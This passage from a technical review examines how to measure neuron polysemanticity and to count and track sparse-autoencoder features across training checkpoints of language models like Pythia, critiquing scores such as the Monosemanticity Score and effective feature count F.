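Individual neurons are special in the hidden layer of an MLP because the activation function works on each neuron's value separately. Rotating the values beforehand would change what the layer computes. The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate all its vectors and adjust the weights that write to it and read from it without changing the model's predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, concludes that it is meaningless to call such coordinates neurons. Polysemanticity scores therefore make sense for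 an MLP's hidden neurons but not for the coordinates of its output, which is added to the residual stream.

### Known features and labelled concepts

In a toy network, the experimenter can switch on one feature at a time and record how each neuron responds. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, scored neuron i by

r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j))),

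where h_i(F_j) is the neuron's activation when only feature j is active, at strength 1, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1. If it responds with 1 to one feature and 0.1 to five others, it scores 1/1.5 = 0.67. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if r_i was above 0.999.

Scoring neurons in trained language models requires labelled text instead. Gurnee and colleagues developed sparse probing, in which a classifier is trained to detect a labelled feature from the activations of one or a few neurons. One of their datasets has more than 28,000 passages from the European Parliament in nine languages. If a single neuron is enough to identify the French passages, it may be a monosemantic "French" neuron. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), such experiments found dedicated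 neurons for high-level features in middle layers, while early layers tended to represent many features in superposition.

A successful probe shows that a neuron tracks one concept, but the neuron may also respond to concepts that were not tested. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly activated neurons for more than one concept. In GPT-2, the top neurons for the two classes of a film-review dataset overlapped by more than 60%. This exceeds the 30% overlap expected from random selections, but neurons that are highly active on all text would also contribute to the excess. The score also depends on the number of concepts tested. If the selections were independent, 9% of neurons would count as polysemantic with two concepts, 47% with five and 85% with ten. Scores from different lists of concepts are therefore not comparable, and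 the list has to stay the same at every checkpoint.

### Top examples and their explanations

Another approach measures the variety in the text that activates a neuron most. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, multiplied each coordinate of the vector entering the MLP by the neuron's weight for that coordinate. The resulting list of products, called the neuron embedding, shows which parts of the input drove the activation. Applying the activation function to the sum of these products gives the neuron's activation.

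Foote applied this to GPT-2 small in three steps:

1. Run 10,000 passages through the model and keep up to 100 examples per neuron that reach at least 75% of its maximum activation.
2. Compute the distance between every two neuron embeddings as one minus their cosine.
3. Merge nearby examples into clusters, stopping at a distance of 0.5.

The number of clusters and the average distance between examples then serve as polysemanticity scores. One neuron in layer 7 had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Foote found such related behaviours common, so a neuron with several clusters does not necessarily respond to *unrelated* features.

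The number of examples sampled affects how many behaviours are counted. In another neuron, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second behaviour by almost 50 to 1. A random sample of 20 examples would miss the second behaviour about two-thirds of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it about one time in seven. A neuron with few strong activations at an early checkpoint may look monosemantic for this reason alone.

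Shared words can make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. A neuron that responds to "bank" in passages about money and about rivers may be detecting the word rather than combining two concepts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared MLP activations in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Sentences that shared a word with different meanings produced more similar activations than sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words. When they applied standard scores to text containing ambiguous words, about 57% of the input pairs that activated the neurons flagged as polysemantic shared a word form. Their correction reclassified about 10% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, but it requires text labelled by meaning.

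The size of this effect may change during training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that features for ambiguous words at first respond to the token regardless of its meaning, and that some later narrow to its most prominent meaning. A neuron's polysemanticity score could then fall because the model has learned to tell the meanings apart.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated explanation score. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of the neuron. A model then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

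This simulation method can give high scores to explanations that are too broad. In EleutherAI's example, an explanation leads the predictor to mark the word "stop" in every context and still earns a high correlation. In detection, EleutherAI's alternative, a language model judges which of several whole passages activate the feature, including some that activate it weakly and some that do not activate it at all. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that detection costs about 150 times less, which makes it more practical for many checkpoints.

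A low explanation score can have causes other than polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to one abstract concept may be harder to describe than one that responds to a single token. The score also depends on which directions in the layer are scored. According to Bau Lab's course notes *Automated Interpretability*, neurons in one layer averaged 0.147, while directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised for the score averaged 0.718, so the layer contained easily explained directions that its neurons did not match. High scores at step 0 also call for caution, because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAE latents from random networks can score nearly as well as latents from trained ones.

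### The Monosemanticity Score

Probing and explaining every neuron takes a lot of compute. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tested a cheaper measure, the Monosemanticity Score, on Pythia models. For a neuron with activation z on one input, it is

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²,

where z̄ is the neuron's mean activation and S² its variance over n inputs. The squared deviations add up to (n − 1)S², so φ averages (n − 1)/n, almost exactly 1, for every neuron that varies at all. Plotting this average across checkpoints would give a flat line whatever the network learned.

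The score becomes informative when the experimenter averages it only over inputs that contain a particular feature, or looks at how often it takes very large values. The next table shows three neurons whose activation is 1 when they respond and 0 otherwise:

| The neuron responds to | Average φ over all inputs | Average φ on inputs with its best feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, present in 10% of inputs | 1 | 9 |
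| One feature, present in 1% of inputs | 1 | 99 |
| Ten features, each in 0.1% of inputs and never together | 1 | 99 |

The first two neurons are equally monosemantic, but the second scores eleven times higher because its feature is rarer. The last two score the same even though one responds to ten times as many features. Telling them apart requires counting how many features have a high conditional average, which again depends on the list. The tail does not distinguish them either, because the average of φ² is the kurtosis of the activations, which is about 98 for both. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) likewise found no meaningful relation in vision models between how sparsely a unit activates and how easily people can interpret it.

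Wang and colleagues checked the score against neurons that sparse probing had identified as monosemantic, using the top ten in each of several Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These neurons scored much higher on inputs with their feature than on other inputs. They also scored higher than ten random neurons, each scored on the feature that suited it best. The test is partly circular, because probing selects neurons whose activations shift when a feature is present, and that shift also raises the conditional score.

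They then drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six model sizes and found the labelled feature with the highest average φ for each neuron. They compared the scores on that feature with the scores on all inputs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The statistic fell as models grew on all three datasets, and Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less monosemantic. But larger models have more neurons, and these may specialise in concepts narrower than the labels, such as a particular construction in French. Such neurons would score low even if each responded to only one thing.

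A different proxy gives a less regular pattern. It multiplies a neuron's bias b by the length of its input weight vector w. If n features that never occur together are evenly spaced around a plane, the formula gives

b‖w‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1).

This is 1/3 for three features, 0 for four and −1 for six, so a lower value should mean a more polysemantic neuron. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found no consistent relation between the proxy and model size. By this measure, Pythia-410M was more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B was less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B.

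The proxy can be computed without text, which is convenient for a study of many checkpoints. However, if all biases start at zero, the proxy is zero for every neuron at step 0, and the formula would assign each neuron four features. The proxy also has the wrong sign for Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, where monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases and polysemantic neurons had small positive ones.

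### Why neuron scores and superposition come apart

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, explain how polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. In their toy network, a penalty on activations pushes each feature towards the single neuron that represents it most strongly at the start of training. Two features have a 1/m chance of starting on the same one of m neurons. In half of those cases, they have opposite signs on that neuron, so a ReLU at the output can separate them. If no input contains both features, sharing the neuron does not increase the loss, and training leaves it in place.

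With d features and m neurons, there are about d²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about d²/(4m). For 256 features, that gives 64 shared neurons when m is 256 and 4 when m is 4,096. Features that share a neuron do overlap, but the packing degree cannot exceed 1 because there are no more features than dimensions. Which neurons become polysemantic depends on the initial weights, so a second training seed would produce different ones. If features did occur together, sharing would raise the loss, and training might remove some of the sharing.

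The learning rate can also change neuron scores while the packing stays fixed. Jermyn and colleagues used a random matrix to compress 512 features, with an average of eight active at once, into 64 dimensions, and trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recover them. All runs used the same input, with eight features per dimension, and reached nearly the same loss, but higher learning rates produced many more monosemantic neurons. In the run with the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons with r_i between 0.9 and 0.999. Networks that started with negative biases became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested.

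In the toy model, training produced different solutions to the same task, so a difference in neuron scores between two runs may come from the optimiser. The smallest Pythia models were trained at higher learning rates than the larger ones. If the toy result also holds for Pythia, the learning rate could explain some of the decline that Wang and colleagues attribute to size.

Dropout may even move the two quantities in opposite directions. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculated what a network gains from redundancy under dropout. If dropout silences 20% of neurons in each of five successive layers, a code with no redundancy keeps 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its information. A redundant code can correct the errors between layers and transmit 80% of the original capacity throughout, but it has to spread the information over many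 neurons, which discourages monosemantic ones.

Their evidence comes from this theory and from image networks, where more dropout made the covariance eigenvalues decay faster. They did not score individual neurons at different dropout rates. Redundancy alone does not make a neuron polysemantic, since three neurons can all respond to the same single feature. In vision models, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found that dropout increased redundancy but made the neurons' concepts clearer.

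Bereska and colleagues measured superposition as the effective number of features, F, in small networks trained on three parity tasks. Raising the dropout rate from 0 to 90% reduced F by up to half, with the steepest fall in narrow networks. They suggest that each feature takes up several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. Neurons would then share more features while the layer represented fewer. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may simply have learned less. The experiment shows that F can fall under dropout, but the rise in polysemanticity remains an inference.

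### Scores across checkpoints

Few studies have scored a language model's neurons at successive checkpoints of one run. According to Ait Hou and Hwa, *From tokens to semantics* (2025) tracked how polysemanticity emerges during training. Bills and colleagues included training time as a variable in their experiments. Most of the other evidence comes from toy networks or units other than neurons.

When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' networks kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. As in Bal's experiments, the networks learned rare features late, and these features barely affected the loss. A flat loss late in training therefore doesn't show that the neurons have stopped changing.

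Yan and colleagues followed Llama-2-7B through preference training, which teaches a finished model to favour some answers over others. They used the dissimilarity between MLP activations on different texts as a proxy for monosemanticity. This dissimilarity rose quickly and then fell. The proxy is even less direct than a neuron score, since two texts can produce different activations whether or not the neurons are monosemantic.

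*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) followed SAE latents through the training of an English–Japanese model, classifying 100 at each checkpoint. The share of uninterpretable latents fell steadily. Latents tied to particular tokens became more common until the middle of training, and latents for broader concepts became more common after that. Neurons might follow a similar path, but an SAE's directions need not match individual neurons, so its latents can become clearer while the neurons stay as polysemantic as before.

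Neurons that never activate, or hardly vary, cause trouble at early checkpoints. Each score handles them differently:

| Score | Result for a ReLU neuron that never activates |
|---|---|
| r_i in a toy network | 0, the value for extreme polysemanticity |
| Sparse probing | No better than guessing |
| Clusters of top examples | Arbitrary, because every example ties for the maximum |
| Correlation with an explanation | Undefined |
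| Monosemanticity Score | Undefined, because the variance is zero |

Jermyn and colleagues initialized some networks with negative biases. No neurons in these networks were active at first, so every r_i was 0. As neurons began to activate, the average score would have risen even if each neuron had responded to several features. In layers with smoother activation functions, a neuron's activation may vary slightly without ever becoming strong. The Monosemanticity Score then divides by a tiny variance, which magnifies fluctuations that have no effect on the rest of the network.

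Dropping inactive neurons separately at each checkpoint changes which neurons contribute to the average. It is safer to plot the number of active neurons alongside the score, and to repeat the calculation for neurons active at every checkpoint. Each neuron should also contribute the same number of activating examples at every checkpoint. If the cluster count rises only when the number of examples rises, the neurons may have become more active without becoming more polysemantic.

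## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Counting an SAE's latents at each checkpoint can help track how many features a layer holds, because the SAE learns its own directions instead of relying on the neurons' axes. But the count also depends on the SAE's settings and on the size of the activations, which changes during training.

The standard SAE turns an activation vector h into n latent values and rebuilds h from them:

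z = ReLU(W_enc h + b), ĥ = z₁u₁ + … + z_n u_n.

Here n is the size of the dictionary, usually several times m, and u_i is the direction of latent i. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The second term, the ℓ1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation, so most latents stay at zero on most tokens.

### Live latents

The simplest count is the number of live latents, which are those active often enough on a sample of text. The rest are called dead. This count can't exceed n, and no value of n is a natural choice. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, and reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew. They also describe a limiting case in which an infinitely large dictionary covers the whole activation space with latents. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly using one latent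 at a time, but would reveal nothing about the network's features.

The count also depends on how a live latent is defined. Gao and colleagues treated a latent as dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. Stecher and colleagues required a latent to be active on at least 0.5% of their 20,000 tokens, or 100 tokens. Their SAEs allowed at most 32 active latents per token, so at most 32/0.005 = 6,400 of the 49,152 latents in each layer's dictionary could meet that threshold, and halving the threshold would double this limit.

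Training matters as much as the threshold. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without precautions. Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that revived dead latents reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on artificial data, reports no such problem for ℓ1 SAEs as long as the penalty increased gradually at the start of training. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), SAEs with fewer active latents took much longer to revive their dead ones, and some never revived them all.

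This is awkward for checkpoint studies, which have to train many SAEs with little compute for each. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists public SAEs of Pythia-70M and its sister model as trained on 2 billion and 8.2 billion tokens. Stecher and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 4,000 batches of 64 activations, about 256,000 in all. When training is that short, it is worth training a few SAEs for much longer to see whether the differences between checkpoints remain.

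A live latent may also duplicate another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared SAE types on Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of about 3,000 latents with about 32 active per token. The ℓ1 SAE had 247 duplicates, about 8% of the dictionary, and almost no dead latents. A count of live latents would have included all the duplicates.

Stecher and colleagues' results show that a live count may reveal little about learning. In Pythia-160M, the total across four layers was 3,327 in the untrained network and 2,408 in the fully trained one. An SAE also finds latents in activations produced by random weights, so the count is not zero at step 0 and need not increase with training.

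The collapse in layer 11 also needs careful interpretation, because the count of 37 at the end of training is a poor estimate of how many features the layer held. An SAE trained about ten times as much found a similar number, 38. But replacing the layer's activations with the original SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing them with their average did. By then the layer had an effective rank of only 13, and the SAE could no longer describe it adequately.

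### Weighting latents by activation

Bereska and colleagues replaced the live count with an entropy, which needs no threshold. Their measure takes five steps at each checkpoint:

1. Train an SAE on the layer's activations.
2. Run the fixed text through the model and the SAE.
3. Add up each latent's values over all tokens, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives its share of activation, p_i.
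4. Compute the number of effective features, F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).
5. Divide by the layer's width to get ψ = F/m.

Because n can be larger than m, F can exceed m, unlike effective rank. Suppose an SAE has five latents and the text has 100 tokens:

| Latent | Tokens where active | Average value there | Total | p_i | −p_i ln p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
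| C | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.322 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.150 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.150 |

The last column adds up to 1.290, so F = e^1.290 = 3.6. In a layer with two dimensions, ψ is 1.8. Five equal shares would give F = 5 and ψ = 2.5.

B and C count equally because F combines how often a latent is active with how strongly. If A's values doubled and nothing else changed, F would fall to 2.8, even though the same five latents would be active on the same tokens. F, the live count and 1/Σp_i² all belong to a family of diversity measures that ecologists use to count species. Here the live count is 5 and 1/Σp_i² is 3.0. Plotting all three helps to show whether a change in F comes from new latents or from a shift in activation among the existing ones.

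### Tests on small networks

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. Sparsity ranged from 0.001 to 0.999, and each feature had 0.7 times the importance of the one before. For each network, they derived a reference value from its weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors and computed ψ from the SAE. The two values correlated at 0.94. The older measure ‖W‖²_F/m, applied to the SAE's weights, gave values between 0.1 and 0.7, while the reference values ranged from 1 to 4.

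The result supports using ψ to rank networks that differ a lot. It gives weaker support for interpreting small changes in ψ between checkpoints, because the range of sparsity was extreme and all the networks had finished training. The correlation could also be high even if every ψ value were too large or too small by the same factor.

Bereska and colleagues also tested the effect of dictionary size, using the parity tasks from the dropout study. The input contains 12 bits in three groups of four and a code that picks one group, and the network has to report whether that group contains an odd number of ones. They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on networks with 64 hidden neurons. F levelled off as the dictionary grew when λ was 0.1 or more, though a λ of 10 suppressed the latents altogether. At λ = 0.01, F was still rising at the largest size, which they attribute to feature splitting,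 in which an SAE divides one feature of the network among several latents.

The best evidence that F has some absolute meaning comes from transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. Some of them were built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. As Bereska and colleagues compressed it into fewer dimensions, ψ rose from about 0.3 towards 1, but no higher. In still narrower networks, F fell along with the width, and the model eventually stopped working. They suggest that these tasks don't allow superposition because their features are active on most inputs. This also makes the test easy for F, because the entropy gives little weight to rare latents and there are few of them here.

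### A fall in F when a network generalises

Bereska and colleagues also tracked F throughout the training of one small network on addition modulo 53. This is a standard setting for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. The network had 48 hidden neurons and trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs. Training ran for 25,000 steps, with a checkpoint saved every 250.

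F fell sharply when the network began to generalise, which the paper places at epoch 60. With batches of 128 examples, an ordinary epoch would last only nine steps, so epoch 60 would come around step 530. "Epoch 60" probably means the 60th checkpoint, at step 15,000.

Bereska and colleagues compared F with the local learning coefficient, the complexity measure in Chen and colleagues' analysis of the toy model. For small ε, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the checkpoint's loss is roughly proportional to a power of ε, and that power is the coefficient. A simpler solution has more nearby weights that work almost equally well, so its coefficient is lower. Bereska and colleagues estimated the coefficient by sampling weights around each checkpoint with noisy gradient steps. It rose early and then declined smoothly, without the sudden drop seen in F, and its correlation with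 F was 0.908.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because both curves decline during training and 100 neighbouring checkpoints from one run are far from independent. The timing of the drop is more interesting. Henighan and colleagues' toy networks stored each memorised example as if it were a feature, so a network that replaces its memorised sums with a general rule may have fewer features to represent. F would then fall even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

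### Two figures for one layer of Pythia-70M

For language models, Bereska and colleagues report F only at the end of training. They used public SAEs with 32,768 latents for each layer of Pythia-70M. F was highest in the MLPs and lowest in attention, and among the MLPs it peaked at layer 1.

The paper gives two values for that peak, 10,000 effective features in the caption of its layer-by-layer plot and 5,600 in the main text. Both figures refer to F and neither is a live count, but the paper does not reconcile them.

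The discrepancy adds to the uncertainty about the width. For this one layer, ψ ranges from 2.7 to 20 depending on which F is divided by which width. A study of checkpoints should publish F, the width and the number of tokens so that readers can recompute the ratio.

### F and interference

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the latents without interference, so they take ψ above 1 to mean superposition. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, which describes a sender who transmits one symbol at a time and gives common symbols shorter codes, whereas in a layer several latents are active at once, each with its own value. If those values vary independently, reading them linearly without interference takes one dimension per latent, however rare the latent is. The five latents in the table would need five dimensions, although F is 3.6.

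The gap can be very large when features are rare. Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions holds 1,001 features, one of which accounts for 90% of all activation while the others share the remaining 10% equally. Then F is 2.8 and ψ is 0.03, even though the layer holds about ten features per dimension. F therefore discounts rare features most heavily, although they are the easiest to store in superposition.

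F can also be too high. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores two features in perpendicular directions, so there is no interference. A large SAE might split a feature such as "this text is French" into latents for French news, French law, French recipes and so on. If it splits each feature into five latents and all ten have equal shares, F is 10 and ψ is 5. The five latents from one feature would have almost the same direction, but F does not depend on the angles between latents. Merging nearly parallel latents before computing F would bring it back to 2, but might also merge distinct features.

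F also doesn't depend on whether the features can be recovered. In the earlier layer with W = [1, −1], an ideal SAE assigns one latent to h = 1 and another to h = −1. The two latents have equal shares, so F is 2 regardless of how often the features are active. With a ReLU decoder and a tolerance of 0.1, however, the packing degree is 2 when each feature is active on 1% of inputs and 0 when each is active on 20%.

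Bereska and colleagues describe F as a proxy for how complex a representation is and advise against reading it as a literal number of features. They say that changing the SAE's settings shifts every measurement, but that comparisons remain valid between networks analysed with identical settings. Comparing checkpoints, however, requires more than identical settings.

### Activation scale

Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation vector grows by a factor c, from h to ch, and the features stay the same. Write the SAE's latent values as c·z. The loss becomes

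‖ch − Σ c z_i u_i‖² + λ Σ c z_i = c² [ ‖h − Σ z_i u_i‖² + (λ/c) Σ z_i ].

The factor c² does not affect which solution is best, so training on the larger activations with penalty λ has the same optimum as training on the original ones with penalty λ/c. If activations grow tenfold, a penalty of 0.1 acts like 0.01, the penalty at which F kept growing with dictionary size in the parity experiment.

For example, suppose two latents have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are active on every token, with values of 1 and 0.2 when there is no penalty. Minimising the loss lowers each value by λ/2, or to zero if the value is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the values become 0.8 and 0, so F is 1. If the activations grow tenfold and λ stays the same, the values become 9.8 and 1.8, and F rises to 1.54 even though the network represents exactly what it did before.

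Differentiating Bereska and colleagues' loss shows that λ is subtracted in the formula for the best latent value, which shrinks weak latents by the largest proportion. Their appendix instead has λ dividing the value, so changing λ would rescale all latents equally and leave their shares unchanged.

Stecher and colleagues measured the average length of activation vectors in Pythia-160M, and their figures give an idea of how large the problem could be. The last column shows how a fixed λ would act on the final checkpoint compared with step 80,000, treating the change as a uniform rescaling:

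| Layer | Length at step 80,000 | Length at step 143,000 | Fixed penalty acts like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.8 | 13.6 | 1.7λ |
| 5 | 26.8 | 17.8 | 1.5λ |
| 8 | 40.1 | 24.5 | 1.6λ |
| 11 | 62.0 | 108.0 | 0.57λ |

None of these changes is tenfold, but they go in opposite directions. With ℓ1 SAEs and a fixed penalty, F would tend to fall in the first three layers and rise in layer 11 even if the features had not changed. This does not affect Stecher and colleagues' own counts, because they did not use an ℓ1 penalty.

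Activation scale may also affect the grokking result. The network was trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights and could have shrunk the activations too. Smaller activations make a fixed penalty act more strongly, which lowers F, and the description of the experiment mentions no correction for scale. Plotting the average activation length beside F would show whether the two fell together.

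Normalising each checkpoint's activations before training its SAE fixes this. Normalising means subtracting the average activation vector, then dividing every vector by the root mean square length of the centred vectors, so that all checkpoints have the same average squared length. Multiplying λ by the root mean square length, instead of dividing the vectors by it, has the same effect at the optimum. Normalising changes the effect of a given λ, so the value of 0.1 from the parity experiment does not carry over. The test for a plateau has to be repeated on the normalised activations, preferably at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint.

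Massive activations can make this correction fail because they dominate the average squared length. In layer 4 of Pythia-160M, the largest direction held about 4% of the variance before training and 93% after it. If the variance in all other directions had stayed the same, the total would have grown nearly 14-fold. Dividing by the root mean square length would then have left activations in those other directions 3.7 times smaller than before training, so the penalty on ordinary features would act 3.7 times as strongly.

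Gao and colleagues normalised every token separately, subtracting the mean of its coordinates and scaling the vector to length one. This stops a few tokens from dominating. Delisle and Tan examined the resulting GPT-2 SAEs and divided the share of variance left unexplained outside the largest direction by the share left unexplained overall. The ratio was 10.9 for the original activations and 1.03 for the normalised ones. But normalising each token discards any information in its length. Dividing by the median length keeps the differences in length between tokens and is robust to outliers.

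### Fixing the number of active latents

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no ℓ1 penalty, which would push the values it keeps towards zero. Its best solution also doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, because multiplying them by c multiplies all the latent values by c and leaves the same k largest. At the same number of active latents, Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ℓ1 SAEs, and the gap widened as the dictionary grew. In the comparison on Pythia-160M in *Beyond SAEs*, TopK produced 15 duplicates and ℓ1 produced 247.

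Normalising is still sensible with TopK. Even if the optimum doesn't depend on scale, an SAE trained for a fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate can get closer to it at one checkpoint than at another.

The drawback of TopK is that k stays fixed even if the network changes. Suppose the average token activates 20 features at one checkpoint and 60 at a later one. With k = 32, the SAE has 12 spare latents at the earlier checkpoint, which it may use to split features or fit noise. At the later one, it has to merge features or leave some out. Both errors affect F, but neither changes the number of active latents, which is always 32. But if reconstruction error rises while F stays flat, the layer may have become richer than the SAE can represent. Repeating the measurement at a few checkpoints with k halved and doubled shows whether the direction of change in F depends on k.

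Massive activations are a problem here too. Delisle and Tan found that on the affected tokens, TopK SAEs with k = 64 used about 63 of their active latents to reconstruct the largest direction, leaving almost none for the token's other content. In GPT-2, about 65 latents reconstructed this direction. These latents hardly change a live count, but they can lower F substantially, because F weights latents by activation and the affected tokens have very large activations. For example, if the other latents alone would give an F of 1,000, and these 65 come to account for half of all activation, split equally among them, F drops to 2 × √(65 × 1,000), or about 510.

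Delisle and Tan's solution is to remove the largest direction from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the direction back afterwards. To count features, one can compute F from the remainder and plot the removed direction's share of variance separately. Reconstruction of the remainder also improved in every model they tested, by 0.8% to 34%.

Matching SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction error does not make their feature counts comparable. When Delisle and Tan added an ℓ1 penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, sparsity and reconstruction error each changed by less than 1%, but the number of latents partly aligned with the largest direction rose from 65 to 1,307, out of 3,072. Every checkpoint on a curve therefore needs the same type of SAE and the same loss. A second curve from the other type of SAE, with normalised activations, is a useful check. If F falls with both ℓ1 and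 TopK, neither a drifting penalty nor a fixed k is likely to explain the whole drop.

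## Following the same features from one checkpoint to the next

The number of features can stay the same between two checkpoints even when new features replace old ones. Detecting this turnover requires a way to recognise the same feature at both checkpoints.

Comparing totals across checkpoints can hide changes in what the latents respond to. In *How LLMs Learn*, an earlier version of *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained six separate SAEs on checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter English–Japanese model, from step 10 to step 988,240. They labelled all 32,768 latents in each dictionary as English, Japanese or mixed, according to the texts that activated them most, but did not match individual latents between checkpoints. The mixed share started high, fell in the middle of training and rose again. At step 100, the mixed latents responded to fragments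 with nothing obvious in common. By the end, they responded to the same idea in both languages, such as phrases that define a term. The share alone would make it look as if late training had partly undone an earlier change.

Following individual latents requires a rule for when two of them count as the same feature. Four procedures use different rules:

| Procedure | Two latents count as the same feature if | Cost for T checkpoints |
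|---|---|---|
| Match separate SAEs | They are active on the same tokens | T full SAE trainings |
| Start each SAE from the previous one | They have the same index in the dictionary | One full training and T − 1 short ones |
| Crosscoder | They share one set of activation values | As much compute as T full trainings, with all checkpoints processed together |
| Fixed dictionary | They have the same direction | One full training |

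### Matching separate SAEs

Stecher and colleagues trained their SAEs independently and matched the latents afterwards. They computed the correlation r between the activations of latents at consecutive checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens. The Hungarian algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, and they accepted a pair only if r was at least 0.5. They counted an unmatched latent as a birth if it was at the later checkpoint and as a death if it was at the earlier one. A chain of matches forms a lineage. Matching takes little compute compared with training the SAEs, since no layer of Pythia-160M had more than 1,074 live latents.

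They report that features formed, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps, under 1% of training, than afterwards. Part of that drop comes from dividing by the number of steps. The first interval between their checkpoints is 1,000 steps and the second is 9,000, so an equal number of births in each would produce a ninefold drop in the rate. Between these intervals, their birth counts fell about eightfold in Pythia-160M, from 1.29 million to 154,000, and about fivefold in Pythia-410M, from 1.41 million to 287,000. These counts include every token on which a new latent is active. Longer intervals also miss latents that form and vanish between checkpoints, so the true slowdown per step is uncertain.

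Matching errors accumulate along a lineage. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents with the broadest activation patterns at step 1,000 had an unbroken lineage to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of those with the narrowest. Such a lineage requires five successive matches, so a 0.6% survival rate corresponds to a 36% chance of a match each time. But two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds learn partly different latents, which is why He and colleagues call this kind of matching error-prone. If only 36% of narrow latents matched between two such SAEs, the 0.6% survival rate would be no evidence that any feature had died. Researchers can measure this error by matching two SAEs from the same checkpoint, and they should report it with any death rate.

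One-to-one matching also records splitting incorrectly. Suppose a latent is active on 5% of tokens, always at the same strength, and the next SAE divides those tokens equally among several latents. If there are two new latents, each correlates with the original at about 0.70, so one counts as its continuation and the other as a birth. If there are four, the correlation falls to 0.49, which is too low for a match, so the split counts as one death and four births.

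Stecher and colleagues found 51 latents in Pythia-160M whose lineages were stable at four or more of the six trained checkpoints. Of these, 37 (73%) were already present at step 1,000, the first of the six. When the researchers required all six checkpoints, the share rose to 100%, which they present as a stronger sign of early commitment. However, the requirement guarantees this result, because any latent present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first.

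Removing the 51 latents together raised the loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for 49 shorter-lived latents at the same layers and similar positions in the hierarchy. The confidence intervals for these two figures overlap, but the gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats. In the smaller model, nearly all the effect came from 19 latents that were hard to interpret, many of which responded to things like encoding-error characters.

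By step 1,000, the activation patterns of these long-lived latents already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were still close to random relative to the final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the step-1,000 directions into the final SAE, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the latents. A direction found at one checkpoint may therefore be useless at another.

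The selection rule makes this result more likely because a latent needed a stable activation pattern to join the long-lived group, but its direction could change freely. A method that favours stable directions provides a better test.

### Starting from the previous SAE

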